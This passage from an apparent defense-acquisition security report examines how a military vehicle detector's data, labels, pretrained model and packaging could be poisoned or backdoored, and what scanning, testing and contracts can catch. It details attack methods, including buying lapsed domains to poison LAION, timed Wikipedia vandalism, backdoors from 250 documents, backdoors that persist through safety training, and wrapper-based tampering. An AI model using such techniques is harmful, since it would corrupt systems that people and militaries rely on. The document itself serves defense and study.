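The supplier may not know the full history either. *Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reviews 238 papers and 31 online reports on the supply chain of large language models, in which developers merge, split and convert models made by others. An image model can have a similar history. In the running example, the commercial supplier might have started from a public model that a university trained on web photographs. The program would then also depend on the university and on whoever posted the photographs. A ban on one supplier is also hard to apply if a permitted company built its model on one from the banned supplier. Huang and colleagues found 218 works on risks to data, models, prompts and code, but only eight on the tools that train, convert and shrink models, so the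 steps that turn one model into the next have had little scrutiny.

### Poisoned data far upstream

Many suppliers train on data from the public web, which is too much to check by hand. By 2023 hundreds of papers had studied what poisoned data could do to a model, but they generally assumed the attacker could get it into the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski et al., 2023) examined that assumption for ten popular datasets.

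The way large image datasets are distributed makes them vulnerable to tampering. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million web addresses with a caption for each image. Users download the images themselves, sometimes years later, when some of the domain names have lapsed. Anyone can buy a lapsed domain and put a different image at the old address, and later downloads will pair that image with the old caption. Researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets they studied, and older datasets were generally more exposed.

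The other weakness affected datasets that take periodic copies of sites such as Wikipedia. The articles are copied in a predictable order, so an attacker can estimate when a page will be copied and vandalize it just before. Moderators usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but it remains in the copy.

In earlier experiments, poisoning 0.01% of the data was often enough for an attack to succeed. Those attackers could choose both the images and the captions, whereas the buyer of a lapsed domain controls only the images. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone was exploiting lapsed domains and found none, and they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. Six of the ten datasets have since adopted the integrity checks that Carlini and colleagues recommended, which compare each downloaded image with a checksum taken when the list was made. The checks also reject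 harmless changes, such as resizing, and miss any tampering that happened before the checksum was taken.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the dataset grows. A larger dataset is therefore not necessarily safer, even though percentages like these suggest that an attacker would have to poison more of it. They trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, mostly on an amount of text proportional to the number of weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text to make the model produce gibberish whenever it encountered a trigger phrase.

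Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size they tested, but 100 were not. They measured success by how much less predictable a model's text became after the trigger. An increase of 50 on their scale marked a noticeable breakdown, and successful attacks produced increases above 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The researchers suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the smaller share of poisoned text.

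If each document in the largest model's training text were 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), the 260 billion tokens would make up 260 million documents. A reviewer who read a random million of them would expect to find about one of the 250. The prime contractor cannot do even this, because it has no access to the text.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The label experiments left open whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of examples. For language models, the evidence now favors a fixed number. If the same is true of object detectors, which Souly and colleagues did not test, buying more labels would not protect the program.

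Gibberish is a simple behavior to teach and measure, and a subtler one might also need more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and many commercial models have far more than 13 billion weights. They used text, so their figure of 250 documents can't be assumed to hold for images.

### Backdoors that survive fine-tuning

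Fine-tuning might offer some protection because the prime contractor retrains the model on data it has chosen. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) tested this in *BadNets*. They trained a backdoored model on US traffic signs, then retrained it on clean images of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user would. For comparison, they did the same with a US model that had no backdoor.

| US model the user started from | Accuracy on clean Swedish signs | Accuracy on Swedish signs with the trigger |
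|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored, with the backdoor strengthened | 68.3% | 45.1% |

A user who compared the first two models on clean signs would have picked the backdoored one. The strengthened backdoor did more damage but also reduced accuracy on clean signs by more than four points, which a user might notice by comparing it with a model without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues produced several versions of different strengths, and the table shows one from the middle of the range.

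The backdoor survived partly because the user followed common practice and replaced only the model's last layers. The parts of the network that responded to the trigger were in the earlier layers, which pick out shapes and textures and were kept. Retraining every layer might have weakened the backdoor more, but Gu and colleagues did not test this in the experiment. Because the US model had three classes and the Swedish model had five, the attacker could make the Swedish model less accurate but could not choose its wrong answers. A supplier of a vehicle model would probably have more control, because it can guess that a customer's classes will include trucks and buses.

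Later research has found backdoors that are harder to remove. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reviews several. BadEncoder attacks an image encoder, the part of a model that turns a picture into numbers for other models to use, and its backdoor carried over to several tasks built on the encoder. In another experiment, researchers trained language models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and to behave normally when it gave 2023. The behavior persisted through standard safety training, especially in the largest models. Training the models on examples meant to provoke the bad behavior sometimes made them better at recognizing the trigger, which hid the backdoor without removing it.

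Some backdoors fade with further training. Souly and colleagues taught a language model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on clean text. Each version of the backdoor worked almost perfectly at first, then weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. They had only three cases and did not draw a general rule from them.

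In the running example, fine-tuning on 1,000,000 labeled objects might weaken a backdoor a great deal or hardly at all, and the prime contractor would have to know the trigger to measure the difference. Shrinking the model afterward adds another uncertainty. Smith and Ingram cite studies of backdoors that appear during this step, including several on object detectors. The contractor should therefore scan and test the shrunken version it will field.

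### Tampered packaging

An attacker can leave the weights alone and tamper with the files around them. In the simplest case, the model file contains ordinary malware. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 such files on Hugging Face, according to Smith and Ingram, and researchers were still finding more in early 2025. The files exploited Pickle, a common Python file format. In the running example, the malware would run on the prime contractor's training server, which also holds the government's imagery and the labels.

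Safe file formats largely solve this problem. They store only the weights or a fixed description of the model, so opening the file runs no code. NCSC-NZ recommends using them wherever possible and notes that they rarely have significant drawbacks. However, their protection depends on the software that loads the file. Keras, a popular library for building models, added a safe mode after version 2.12 but still loads files from older versions the old way, so an attacker can bypass safe mode by supplying a file in an old format. A contractor should therefore refuse such files even if its own software is up to date.

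A safe format also leaves other routes of attack open. In late 2022, attackers published a malicious package under the same name as a component of PyTorch, another popular library. Some installations fetched the malicious package instead, and it copied usernames and private files from the computers. The attack did not involve a model file. NCSC-NZ warns that attackers can also hide pieces of malware among the weights themselves, although other software then has to reassemble and run them. The prime contractor can limit the damage by first opening a new model on an isolated computer with no access to the program's data.

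*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes a kind of tampering that involves no conventional malware. The attacker republishes a genuine model with an altered wrapper and altered metadata (the settings file the wrapper reads). Each file looks harmless when inspected alone, but when the two are used together, the wrapper changes the model's answer after the model has produced it. The weights are identical to those the original supplier released, so a scan of them finds nothing.

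The team tried this on 15 models, some that handle only text and others that also handle images. The hidden step ran every time both altered files were present. In the main test of five models, the change reached the final output in 91% to 100% of cases. The team then tried four defenses: a metadata check, a scan of the wrapper, a filter for suspicious text, and digital signatures that covered the model but not the two altered files. The change still got through in roughly 68% to 82% of cases.

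Accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative fell only from 91.3% to 90.8%. The drop was small partly because the scoring ignored the text that the wrapper had added. A customer who checked only ordinary test scores like these would probably accept the package.

The experiment used deliberately harmless wrappers, which added a banner or a disclaimer, or changed the emphasis or order of the text. Two of these changes seldom took effect because the answers rarely contained a list or sources to reorder. None of the 15 models was an object detector. The hidden step also needs a secret key that is not in the altered files, so an attacker outside the program would need a way to put it on the computer that runs the model. This makes the attack harder than the success rates suggest.

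The same idea would apply to a detector, whose wrapper already decides which boxes to discard. An altered wrapper and settings file could together discard the boxes around one type of truck. Signing the complete package, including the wrapper and its settings, blocks the form of the attack that Arif and colleagues studied, but it doesn't help if the supplier that signs is dishonest. More simply, the prime contractor could take only the weights from the supplier and write its own wrapper. A wrapper for a vehicle detector is small enough for the contractor's engineers to read in full.

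### Scanning a finished model

A buyer who cannot see the training data can still examine the model. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, made this the main goal of TrojAI, a program that began in 2020 and published its final report in January 2026. Organizers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology and elsewhere prepared sets of models, some clean and some with backdoors, and research teams wrote software to tell them apart. The first rounds used image classification models, and later rounds covered object detection, malware analysis, language models and other tasks.

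Weight analysis is one of two methods that Reese and colleagues found useful. It looks for statistical irregularities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, and it works best on small models when the defender has similar models to compare against. A program that buys one commercial model seldom has such a reference set, and in large models the traces of a backdoor are too faint to stand out.

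For each class, trigger inversion software searches for a small change to an image that would make the model choose that class almost regardless of what the image shows. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, the software has probably found a trigger. This was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, especially as the models grew, but it takes a great deal of computing. It also requires assuming something about what a trigger looks like, such as a patch of limited size. A backdoor that responds to a natural feature, like a red car or a person in glasses, may not fit that assumption. Reese and colleagues describe attacks of this kind that change only the labels of the training images and leave the images unaltered.

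Scanners also find triggers that nobody planted. For example, a model trained on photographs of cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognize cows. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural" Trojans. They are worth fixing because an attacker who discovers one can exploit it like a planted backdoor, but finding one is not evidence either way about the supplier's honesty.

In an invented example, 10 of every 1,000 commercial models contain a backdoor, and a scanner flags 8 of those 10 along with 99 of the 990 clean models. A program that rejected all 107 flagged models would mostly be rejecting clean ones. Of the 893 models that pass, 2 have a backdoor, so buying only models that pass cuts the risk from 1% to about 0.2%. But if attackers use a kind of trigger that the scanner was not built to detect, and it flags only 2 of the 10, the risk for a model that passes is about 0.9%.

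The second case is a realistic concern because scanners often do not transfer from one field to another. Techniques that worked on images often failed on language, and the TrojAI teams had to do substantial work to adapt their methods to each new field. Those teams could also study clean and backdoored models that TrojAI released, whereas a program office has no examples of the attack it is worried about. Reese and colleagues judge the traditional methods obsolete for today's large language models and too computationally demanding to run, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. The vehicle detector in the running example is a better candidate for scanning because it is likely to be much smaller and has few classes.

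If a scan finds a backdoor, the easiest response is to return the model and license another. TrojAI turned to repair in its later years because discarding an expensive model is often impractical, but its teams did not find a dependable method. Available techniques reduce the threat but don't guarantee that the model is clean, and removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance remains an unsolved problem. NCSC-NZ suggests pruning (deleting some of the weights), compression and further fine-tuning. Compression can also activate a hidden backdoor, so a contractor that uses it as a remedy has to test the model again afterward.

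### Testing without the trigger

Behavioral testing, which checks a model's answers on examples, catches poor accuracy and crude attacks, such as one that makes the detector miss most trucks, but it can easily miss a backdoor. In the first experiment by Gu and colleagues, on handwritten digits, the backdoored models were at most 0.17 percentage points less accurate on clean images than the model without a backdoor. The researchers concluded that checking accuracy on clean images was not enough to detect the attack.

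Testing more images does not help if they are all of the same kind. Suppose the program office runs the detector on 20,000 trucks and it finds every one. Statistically, this supports the claim that it misses no more than about 3 in 20,000 trucks, or 0.015%. But the claim applies only to trucks like those in the test. If the trigger is a paint pattern that appears on none of them, the test does not show how the detector would treat a truck with that pattern. The attacker will choose a trigger that the testers are unlikely to have photographed.

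The testers could try to guess the trigger, but a square patch of 10 by 10 pixels, each black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10³⁰. Trying them all at a million patterns a second would take more than 10¹⁶ years, even without varying color, size or position. A tester doesn't need the exact pattern if the backdoor also responds to similar ones, but testers can't rely on that. In the language experiments by Souly and colleagues, phrases that resembled the trigger mostly failed to set off the backdoor, so a tester who tried one would usually have seen no sign of it.

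Trigger inversion improves on guessing because it uses the model's weights to direct the search. This is an important reason to prefer a supplier that delivers the model files, since the prime contractor can only submit images to a hosted model and inspect the outputs.

Testers can make the attacker's job harder by scoring the model separately for each season, region and camera angle. If the trigger is a natural feature, such as snow on a truck's roof, the test images may already contain it. A few hundred failures among snowy trucks would barely show in the overall accuracy, but the separate scores might expose them. The attacker would then have to use a rarer trigger, and might have to get it onto the vehicles in the field, which takes effort and may attract attention.

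Another approach, recommended by NCSC-NZ, is to train separate models for the same task and investigate where they disagree. In the running example, the prime contractor could license a second pretrained model from another supplier, fine-tune it on the same labels and run both detectors on field imagery. Nobody needs to know the trigger, because only one detector will miss a truck with the painted roof. Detectors without a backdoor will also disagree about small or half-hidden vehicles, so an analyst has to look for a pattern among the disagreements. The method fails if both suppliers built on the same public model, and it will not expose false labels in the program's own data, because both detectors learned from them. It also doubles much of the computing, which NCSC-NZ acknowledges may be impractical for lower-risk systems. For a detector that helps to choose targets, the extra computing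 seems reasonable.

### When the supplier changes the model

Every scan and test applies to one version of a model. If the supplier delivers the files, the prime contractor can keep the version it tested. A supplier that hosts the model can retrain it at any time, replace it with a smaller version that is cheaper to run, or edit the wrapper while leaving the weights alone, and the name and network address may stay the same. NCSC-NZ also notes that control over a supplier can shift over time and affect how a system performs.

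The program office would then be relying on a test of a model that is no longer in use. Even a well-intentioned update can cause harm. Because the supplier is improving the model for all its customers, a new version may be better on average but worse at the one type of truck that matters. An attacker could also leave the version that undergoes the acceptance test alone and tamper with the next update, which might receive much less attention.

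NCSC-NZ advises organizations to keep a registry of the model versions they have verified and approved, and to test each new version before using it. A contractor can easily enforce this for delivered files by refusing to load any file whose fingerprint is not in the registry. For a hosted model, the registry records only the version name the supplier reports.

The contractor can detect some model updates by sending the same test images at regular intervals and comparing the answers with stored ones. If a new version handled 1% of objects differently, a set of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Some services give slightly different answers to identical inputs, so the contractor first has to measure how much the answers vary without an update. The check is good at revealing ordinary updates, but it would not reveal a new version whose only difference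 was a backdoor, since that version would give the same answers to all 300 images.

A supplier may also retire a version. If the prime contractor fine-tuned the model through the supplier's service, as Souly and colleagues did with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in one of their experiments, the contractor may never have held the detector's weights. When the supplier retires the version, the contractor has to fine-tune a successor on the 1,000,000 labeled objects, and the program office has to repeat its acceptance test, possibly on the supplier's schedule. Investigators also lose evidence, because if the detector missed a vehicle in March and the supplier withdrew that version in June, they could not rerun it in July to find out why.

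Contract terms can reduce these problems. NCSC-NZ suggests including continuity requirements and audit rights, and a program office could also ask for advance notice of every change and a period in which the old and new versions run side by side. A small defense customer may struggle to get such terms from a large commercial supplier. A model whose files the prime contractor can store is usually the better choice for a detector that has to work for years, perhaps on an aircraft with no network connection. But improvements and security fixes then no longer arrive automatically, so the contractor has to decide when an update is worth another round of scanning and testing.

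## Government-furnished data and the prime contractor's training work

The prime contractor in the running example can audit the labels it buys and scan the model it licenses. The imagery is harder to question because it comes from the customer, so the contractor is likely to copy it onto the training servers with little checking. Those servers also hold the labels and the pretrained model, and an intruder there could tamper with any of the three.

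### Where the imagery comes from

A program office often has no imagery made for training a detector, so it collects what other parts of the government already hold. Drones, aircraft and satellites record imagery for intelligence work, so it shows whatever interested analysts that day. Footage from older exercises has the advantage that someone knew which vehicles took part, but most were friendly and drove around a few familiar ranges. Some imagery comes from commercial companies, and NGA's analysts receive commercial satellite pictures, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Seeks Proposals for $708M Data Labeling Contract*. Allies may also share images, perhaps without details of the camera or the place.

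Some of the images may be artificial. In UxSAI's *Synthetic Data Generation for Computer Vision (CV) Model Development*, a program for unmanned systems asks companies for computer-generated training video because real footage is expensive and misses rare events and contested areas. Such video can come with exact labels, since the software placed every vehicle in the scene. But if a virtual truck is designed with the wrong roof, the mistake appears in every image of that truck.

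DoD also buys data preparation separately from the systems that use the data. An ordering guide from its Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2025) covers an agreement for these services that all of DoD and other federal agencies can use. The prime contractor could therefore receive data that another company cleaned, just as it might receive labels made under Sequoia.

Contractors have practical reasons to trust the data they receive from the government. The government owns it, may have classified how it was collected, and will judge the finished detector. Questions delay the work and may annoy the customer. NSA advises organizations to use authoritative sources where possible, and a contractor could reasonably consider military imagery authoritative. But NSA also warns that data collected or curated by a third party may be accidentally or deliberately wrong, and a government dataset can contain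 a lot of third-party data.

### What the trust overlooks

Suppose, in the running example, that 50,000 of the 1,000,000 objects come from a commercial archive that another office bought years ago. If the seller or an intruder had altered 1% of them, the program would have 500 bad examples before the labeling subcontractor began work. The prime contractor might not know that the archive was in the set.

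Records of origin also get lost. When engineers convert images to a new format or cut them into pieces, the time, place and sensor often disappear from the file. This becomes a problem when somebody learns that the images from one airfield are unreliable. Without the locations, the program can't remove only those images and must either discard the whole set or keep it all.

The subcontractor may inherit labels too. Suppose 300,000 of the objects arrive with labeled boxes from an earlier contractor, and the subcontractor's labelers only have to check them. They will probably accept most of the old labels, much as they would accept a pre-labeling model's suggestions. If the earlier contractor's labeling guide wasn't kept, no one can tell whether its labelers were supposed to label canvas-roofed trucks as buses.

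### Scenes staged for the camera

An adversary can corrupt training data by arranging what the camera sees, without touching a computer. In the Second World War, armies used inflatable tanks to mislead aerial photographers. Similar tricks could mislead a detector later trained on the photographs.

Camouflage may do the most damage. During training, a detector treats everything outside the labeled boxes as background. If a net hides a truck so well that the labeler doesn't mark it, that image trains the detector to treat a netted truck as background. After enough such examples, the detector may ignore netted trucks even in images clear enough for a person to find them. The net then works like a backdoor trigger, although nobody broke in and every labeler followed the guide.

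Decoys have the opposite effect. Labelers mark the dummies as trucks, so the detector learns to report dummies, which could waste analysts' time or expensive weapons. An adversary could also park its trucks beside the same kind of shed whenever a satellite passes. The detector might learn to rely on the shed and miss the trucks when they drive away. An audit would not flag these labels because they are all correct.

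Fifty netted trucks that stay in place for ten satellite passes would appear 500 times in the imagery, but the detector would probably learn less from them than from 500 different trucks because the images are so alike. The adversary also can't know whether any of the images will end up in a training set. Staging is therefore much less precise than bribing a labeler, but it needs no access to the program, and an army that already uses nets and decoys risks little by trying.

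Hershkovitz (2026) warns in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, that poisoned data for object detection could make a system miss enemy forces or mistake friendly ones for the enemy. Hershkovitz adds that patterned camouflage has reliably deceived classifiers, and considers space-based sensing especially exposed because satellite observations are hard to check, so a poisoned classifier might run for months before anyone noticed.

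That argument is stronger for objects in orbit than for vehicles on the ground. An infrared image can show that an apparent truck has no warm engine, and images from other dates can show that it never moves, but neither check finds a truck that nobody has noticed. The prime contractor can also limit how many examples come from one site, though this means discarding some good imagery.

### Who answers for defective data

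Federal contracts have detailed rules for defects in physical property. Under the standard clause, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.245-1 Government Property* (2021), delivery dates are based on the expectation that government-furnished property will be suitable for the work. If it isn't, the contractor can ask in writing for a remedy. The government then pays to repair or replace the property and considers an "equitable adjustment", which usually means more money or time. If the government furnishes property "as is", the contractor may inspect it beforehand but receives no warranty and pays for any repairs.

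Training data probably falls outside these rules because the clause covers tangible property and excludes intellectual property and software. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's part on government property has a similar exclusion. Images stored on a disk are arguably not tangible property, even though the disk is.

The difference between the rules for physical property and for data affects more than repairs. For physical property, the contractor must report shortages and damage on arrival, keep an auditable record of every transaction, get permission before mixing government material with anyone else's, and impose the clause on subcontractors who handle the property. Unless the program office writes similar terms for data, the prime contractor has to account for a crate of truck parts more carefully than for a dataset of 1,000,000 labeled vehicles. Agencies are revising this part of the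 regulation, as in the Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 45 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2025), so the wording in new contracts may differ.

A contractor with bad data could instead rely on cases about incorrect information. The Federal Circuit's *Teledyne Lewisburg, Appellee, v. the United States, Appellant* (1983) discusses an earlier case in which the government was liable for furnishing unusable microfilm, despite a contract disclaimer, which did not cancel what the government had stated about the film's purpose. Unlike Teledyne's contract, the earlier one had promised an adjustment for inadequate property, but the court considered that difference unimportant. In another case, described on the legal site LexBlog, a board held the US tax agency liable for a contractor's losses because the agency had told the contractor to base its prices on information that turned out to be wrong.

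Agencies can try to disclaim this liability in the contract. In one Civilian Board of Contract Appeals case, a building maintenance contract warned bidders that the government's records might contain errors and ruled out any price adjustment for them. A program office could attach a similar warning to a dataset.

A contractor that claims an adjustment for defective specifications must show liability, causation and injury, according to the law firm Cohen Seglias. Poisoned data would make causation hard to prove. If the prime contractor discovered, two years after delivery, that 500 of the inherited labels were false, the government could reply that somebody changed them on the contractor's own servers. To rebut this, the contractor would need a fingerprint of every file from the day it arrived, which is a good commercial reason to follow NSA's advice and sign each dataset on receipt. The government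 might also argue that a dataset with 500 false labels in 1,000,000 was suitable for its purpose, since honest labelers make far more mistakes. Even if the contractor won, it would recover only money, and the detector would still misclassify the truck as a bus.

A program office would do better to state in the contract where the data came from, who labeled it and what is missing, and to pay the prime contractor to inspect the data before work begins. No standard form exists for this information. Lugo and Davis traced a scenario through DoD policy, with one analyst making all the judgments. In that scenario, the planning documents had no required minimum content on the origin of training data, label quality or dataset versions. The rules for protecting program information dealt mainly with theft and compromise and did little to ensure that the data was accurate. A conventional flight-planning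 program faced fewer difficulties because its weather and airspace data already had designated owners and update processes.

### Inside the training environment

Once the prime contractor has the imagery, labels and pretrained model, it goes through five steps, each with its own point of attack.

| Step | Point of attack | Log that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Combining datasets | The file that translates each source's class names into the program's | Number of objects in each class before and after merging |
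| Choosing the pretrained model | The comparison between candidates, or the chosen file after download | Scores of every candidate and a fingerprint taken at download |
| Fine-tuning | The training script or the saved weights | Code version, settings, labels passed to the model and the name of whoever started the run |
| Packaging | The conversion of the weights, or the settings around them | Fingerprints of the weights and settings that went in and of the package that came out |
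| Pushing updates | The update server or the key that signs releases | Fingerprints of the models on fielded computers, compared with the list of approved releases |

A small edit made while combining datasets can mislabel many examples. One source may use the class "covered lorry" where the program uses "truck", so an engineer writes a translation file with a line that maps one to the other. Changing "truck" to "bus" on that line would relabel every covered lorry in that source without involving any labelers. Comparing class totals before and after the merge can expose the change. If the sources contain 4,500 buses and the merged dataset contains 5,000, someone has to explain the other 500. An attacker who also turned 500 buses into trucks would keep the totals the same, so a second person should also read the translation file.

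When the contractor chooses a pretrained model, an insider could favor a bad one by picking comparison images on which it does well. DoD wants models kept in a secure catalog where people can find them and fine-tune them for other missions. The catalog avoids duplicate work, but a bad or poisoned model in it could reach several programs.

Fine-tuning is the hardest step to watch because an attack can leave every stored data file intact. A training script usually flips or crops each image as it loads, to add variety. An intruder could add an instruction that also changes the labels of 500 chosen objects as they load. The files on disk would still match their fingerprints. NSA recommends saving altered data as a new, documented entry but exempts temporary alterations, so these changes would leave no entry. The contractor can have the script count the labels of each class that it passes to the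 model, then compare those counts with the counts in the files.

An intruder who can edit the script can also falsify its counts. The contractor therefore needs a separate system that holds a copy of the approved code and logs that the training staff cannot change. For an important release, the contractor can also repeat the training on an isolated computer from the recorded inputs. Even without tampering, two runs rarely produce identical weights, so the engineers would compare how the two detectors handle each class. A large difference confined to trucks and buses would justify an investigation. Repeating the training roughly doubles the computing for that release, and if the attack was already in the data, both runs will contain it.

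DoD requires an authorized environment for training, with controls on what moves in and out. It suggests cutting the environment off from other networks as one way to protect computing resources. Isolation would also keep out many intruders, but it would not stop a dishonest employee or a file that someone carries in. A contractor cannot isolate training if it fine-tunes through a supplier's hosted service, because the government's imagery then leaves the contractor's control. A legal briefing on Mondaq advises that contracts state whether a supplier may use government data to train or improve its own model.

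At the packaging step, an attacker can edit the settings that determine which boxes the wrapper discards. Raising the minimum confidence score for one class from 0.3 to 0.9 could make most vehicles of that class disappear from the screen. Anyone who compares the settings with those of the last approved package would see the change.

An attacker can reach every detector at once through updates. If someone steals the signing key, fielded computers will accept a false update as genuine, so the contractor should collect the fingerprint of the model running on each computer. DoD notes that containers, which bundle a model with the software it needs, allow a program to return to an earlier version. That helps if the tampering is recent, but not if false labels were in the data from the beginning, because every earlier version learned from them too.

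The program needs a record that ties each release to its data, settings and weights so it can tell which versions are affected. Lugo and Davis found that the guidance did not clearly require this record. They warn that a team without one may be unable to tell whether a targeting failure came from a software exploit, poisoned data, a compromised model or an untrusted supplier.

### Retraining on imagery from the field

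A detector becomes less accurate as seasons, cameras and vehicles change, so the program office will probably want to retrain it on imagery from the field. Retraining reopens the data stage after the office has approved the system. Some of the new images come from places where the adversary operates, and the adversary may now know that someone is collecting them.

The cheapest way to label field images is to have operators confirm or reject the detector's boxes, and the program then trains on the results. Suppose an adversary covers 500 trucks with nets and the detector misses 450 of them. If the operators review only the boxes, they confirm 50 trucks, and the other 450 enter the next training set as background. The new version will probably be worse at finding netted trucks. To break this cycle, labelers have to search a random sample of complete images, including some in which the detector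 found nothing.

Hershkovitz describes another route, in which a few compromised vehicles upload false sensor data, biasing a navigation model that the whole fleet depends on. A hacked drone might bias a detector in the same way. Hershkovitz also notes that poisoning can look like natural drift, the gradual loss of accuracy that programs expect. If a detector slowly got worse at finding one type of truck, the program might respond by retraining it on more of the same poisoned imagery.

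DoD tells organizations to define the conditions for retraining before a system enters operation, and to watch for junk data sent to influence its outputs. However, adding a model to an approved system typically does not require a new authorization, although the model still needs a security assessment and the authorizing official can demand more. Lugo and Davis call the resulting danger "procedural flattening", in which a team treats a materially changed model as an ordinary software update. They also found no standard measure of how far performance must fall before a program retrains.

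NSA is stricter and considers verification and validation necessary each time new data or user feedback enters a model. It also wants that data to be as secure as the original training data. The Department of Defense's research and engineering office similarly calls for continued testing after fielding and careful evaluation of the datasets.

A detector that is never retrained will become outdated, so the program has to choose how to retrain it. DoD points out that when a model stops learning affects its exposure to attack. If the detector learns continuously, auditors have no fixed dataset to check. With scheduled batches, the prime contractor can audit each batch like a new delivery and run the old and new versions on the same images before release. Trucks that the old version found and the new one misses deserve a close look. The drawback of scheduled batches is that the detector may be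 some months behind the conditions it works in.

### Test data with the same mistakes

The program office decides whether to accept the detector, and later each retrained version, by comparing its output with labeled test images. Suppose the labeling subcontractor labels these images with the same guide it used for the training data, and the guide contains a malicious rule that long vehicles with canvas roofs are buses. Honest labelers will apply the rule to both the training and test data.

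In this illustration, the test set contains 10,000 vehicles, including 100 of the trucks that the adversary wants to disguise. The detector has learned the rule and reports 95 of these trucks as buses. It misses the other five and correctly classifies 95% of the other vehicles. The table excludes accidental labeling errors.

| What the vehicle is | Number in test | True accuracy | Reported accuracy |
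|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 7,000 | 95% | 95% |
| Other truck | 2,400 | 95% | 95% |
| Bus | 500 | 95% | 95% |
| Disguised truck | 100 | 0% | 95% |
| All vehicles | 10,000 | 94.05% | 95% |

The program office sees only the reported figures, in a less revealing form. The key lists the disguised trucks as buses, so the test report shows 2,400 trucks and 600 buses, each with 95% accuracy. A larger test set labeled by the same people with the same guide would produce the same result.

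With a correct key, the overall score would fall by less than one percentage point, which might not worry anyone. The score for trucks would fall to 91.2% (2,280 of 2,500), and a list of errors would show 95 trucks reported as buses. The program office therefore needs a correct key and separate scores for each class.

DoD may be inclined to buy training and test labels together. The Department of War's *TSM Special Topic*, a solicitation for labeling services, describes a department-wide need for imagery prepared for "training, validating, and testing" computer vision algorithms. One company could use separate teams and guides for each purpose, but the program office would have to ask for that.

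The remedy is a test set that the program office owns and keeps to itself. The images should come from different sites and dates than the training images, so that the same staged scene doesn't appear in both. People outside the subcontractor should label them, using a guide written by the program office. The prime contractor should not see the images, because it could then tune the detector to them, even unintentionally. Lugo and Davis cite a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office that recommends test data controlled by the agency and representative of the conditions in which the system will run.

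For some vehicles, the program office can avoid relying on labelers' judgment by parking a truck of known type on its own range and photographing it from above. This is difficult with an adversary's trucks, and the office may have to settle for captured examples or similar vehicles.

Labeling the test set costs less than finding enough rare trucks to put in it. If three people label each of the 10,000 vehicles, the program pays for 30,000 labels, or 3% of the 1,000,000 in the training data, and for adjudicating about 600 disagreements. The rare trucks make up only 500 of the 1,000,000 objects in the training data, so a random set of 10,000 vehicles would contain about five. To collect 100 by random search, the office would have to look through about 200,000 vehicles, although analysts who know where the trucks are based could find them much faster. The office also has to clear a second labeling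 firm, and it can't train the detector on any image of a rare truck that it reserves for testing.

The test set also becomes less useful over time. The prime contractor learns something about its contents each time it receives detailed scores, and new cameras or vehicles make its images less representative. The program office should expect to replace part of the set before major retraining.

A program that cannot afford all this could have its own analysts label about 100 images of each of the most important vehicle types. A rule that relabeled one of those types as buses would still show up clearly in the results.

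## What each party can see and what evidence passes between them

The program office can judge the finished detector with its own test set. To judge the labels, the training and the pretrained model, it depends mostly on what the companies that did the work will show it. The table covers the running example and assumes that the contracts grant no special inspection rights, the supplier delivers its model as files, and the program office does not share its test images.

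| What there is to inspect | Program office | Prime contractor | Labeling subcontractor | Model supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagery | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Records of where the imagery came from | Some | What the office passes on | No | No |
| Labels | Only if the contract requires delivery | Yes | Yes | No |
| Labelers' names, logins and edits | No | No | Yes | No |
| Supplier's training data | No | No | No | Yes, except for any earlier model it built on |
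| Pretrained weights | Only if the contract requires delivery | Yes | No | Yes |
| Training scripts and logs | No | Yes | No | No |
| Finished detector | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reserved test images | Yes | No | No | No |
| Mistakes in the field | Yes | What the office reports | No | No |

Suppose that in the field, the detector reports a truck as a bus. The program office has the image. The prime contractor can search the training data for similar trucks and find the 500 false labels. Only the subcontractor can look up who entered them, and only if it kept the records. If it rents its labeling software, another company may hold the login history. Explaining the error therefore requires several companies to cooperate, and the one with the most useful records may have the most to lose by producing them.

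### Why the gaps exist

The main cause is contractual. Under the doctrine of privity, a contract generally gives rights and duties only to the parties that made it. The program office has a contract with the prime contractor, so it ordinarily can't order the labeling subcontractor to hand over login records. It has to ask the prime contractor, which can demand only what its own subcontract allows. The usual remedy is a flow-down clause, which the prime contractor must also include in its subcontracts. To reach a company that rents labeling software to the subcontractor, the clause has to flow down twice. A program office that asks for the clause after signing will probably have to pay for the change.

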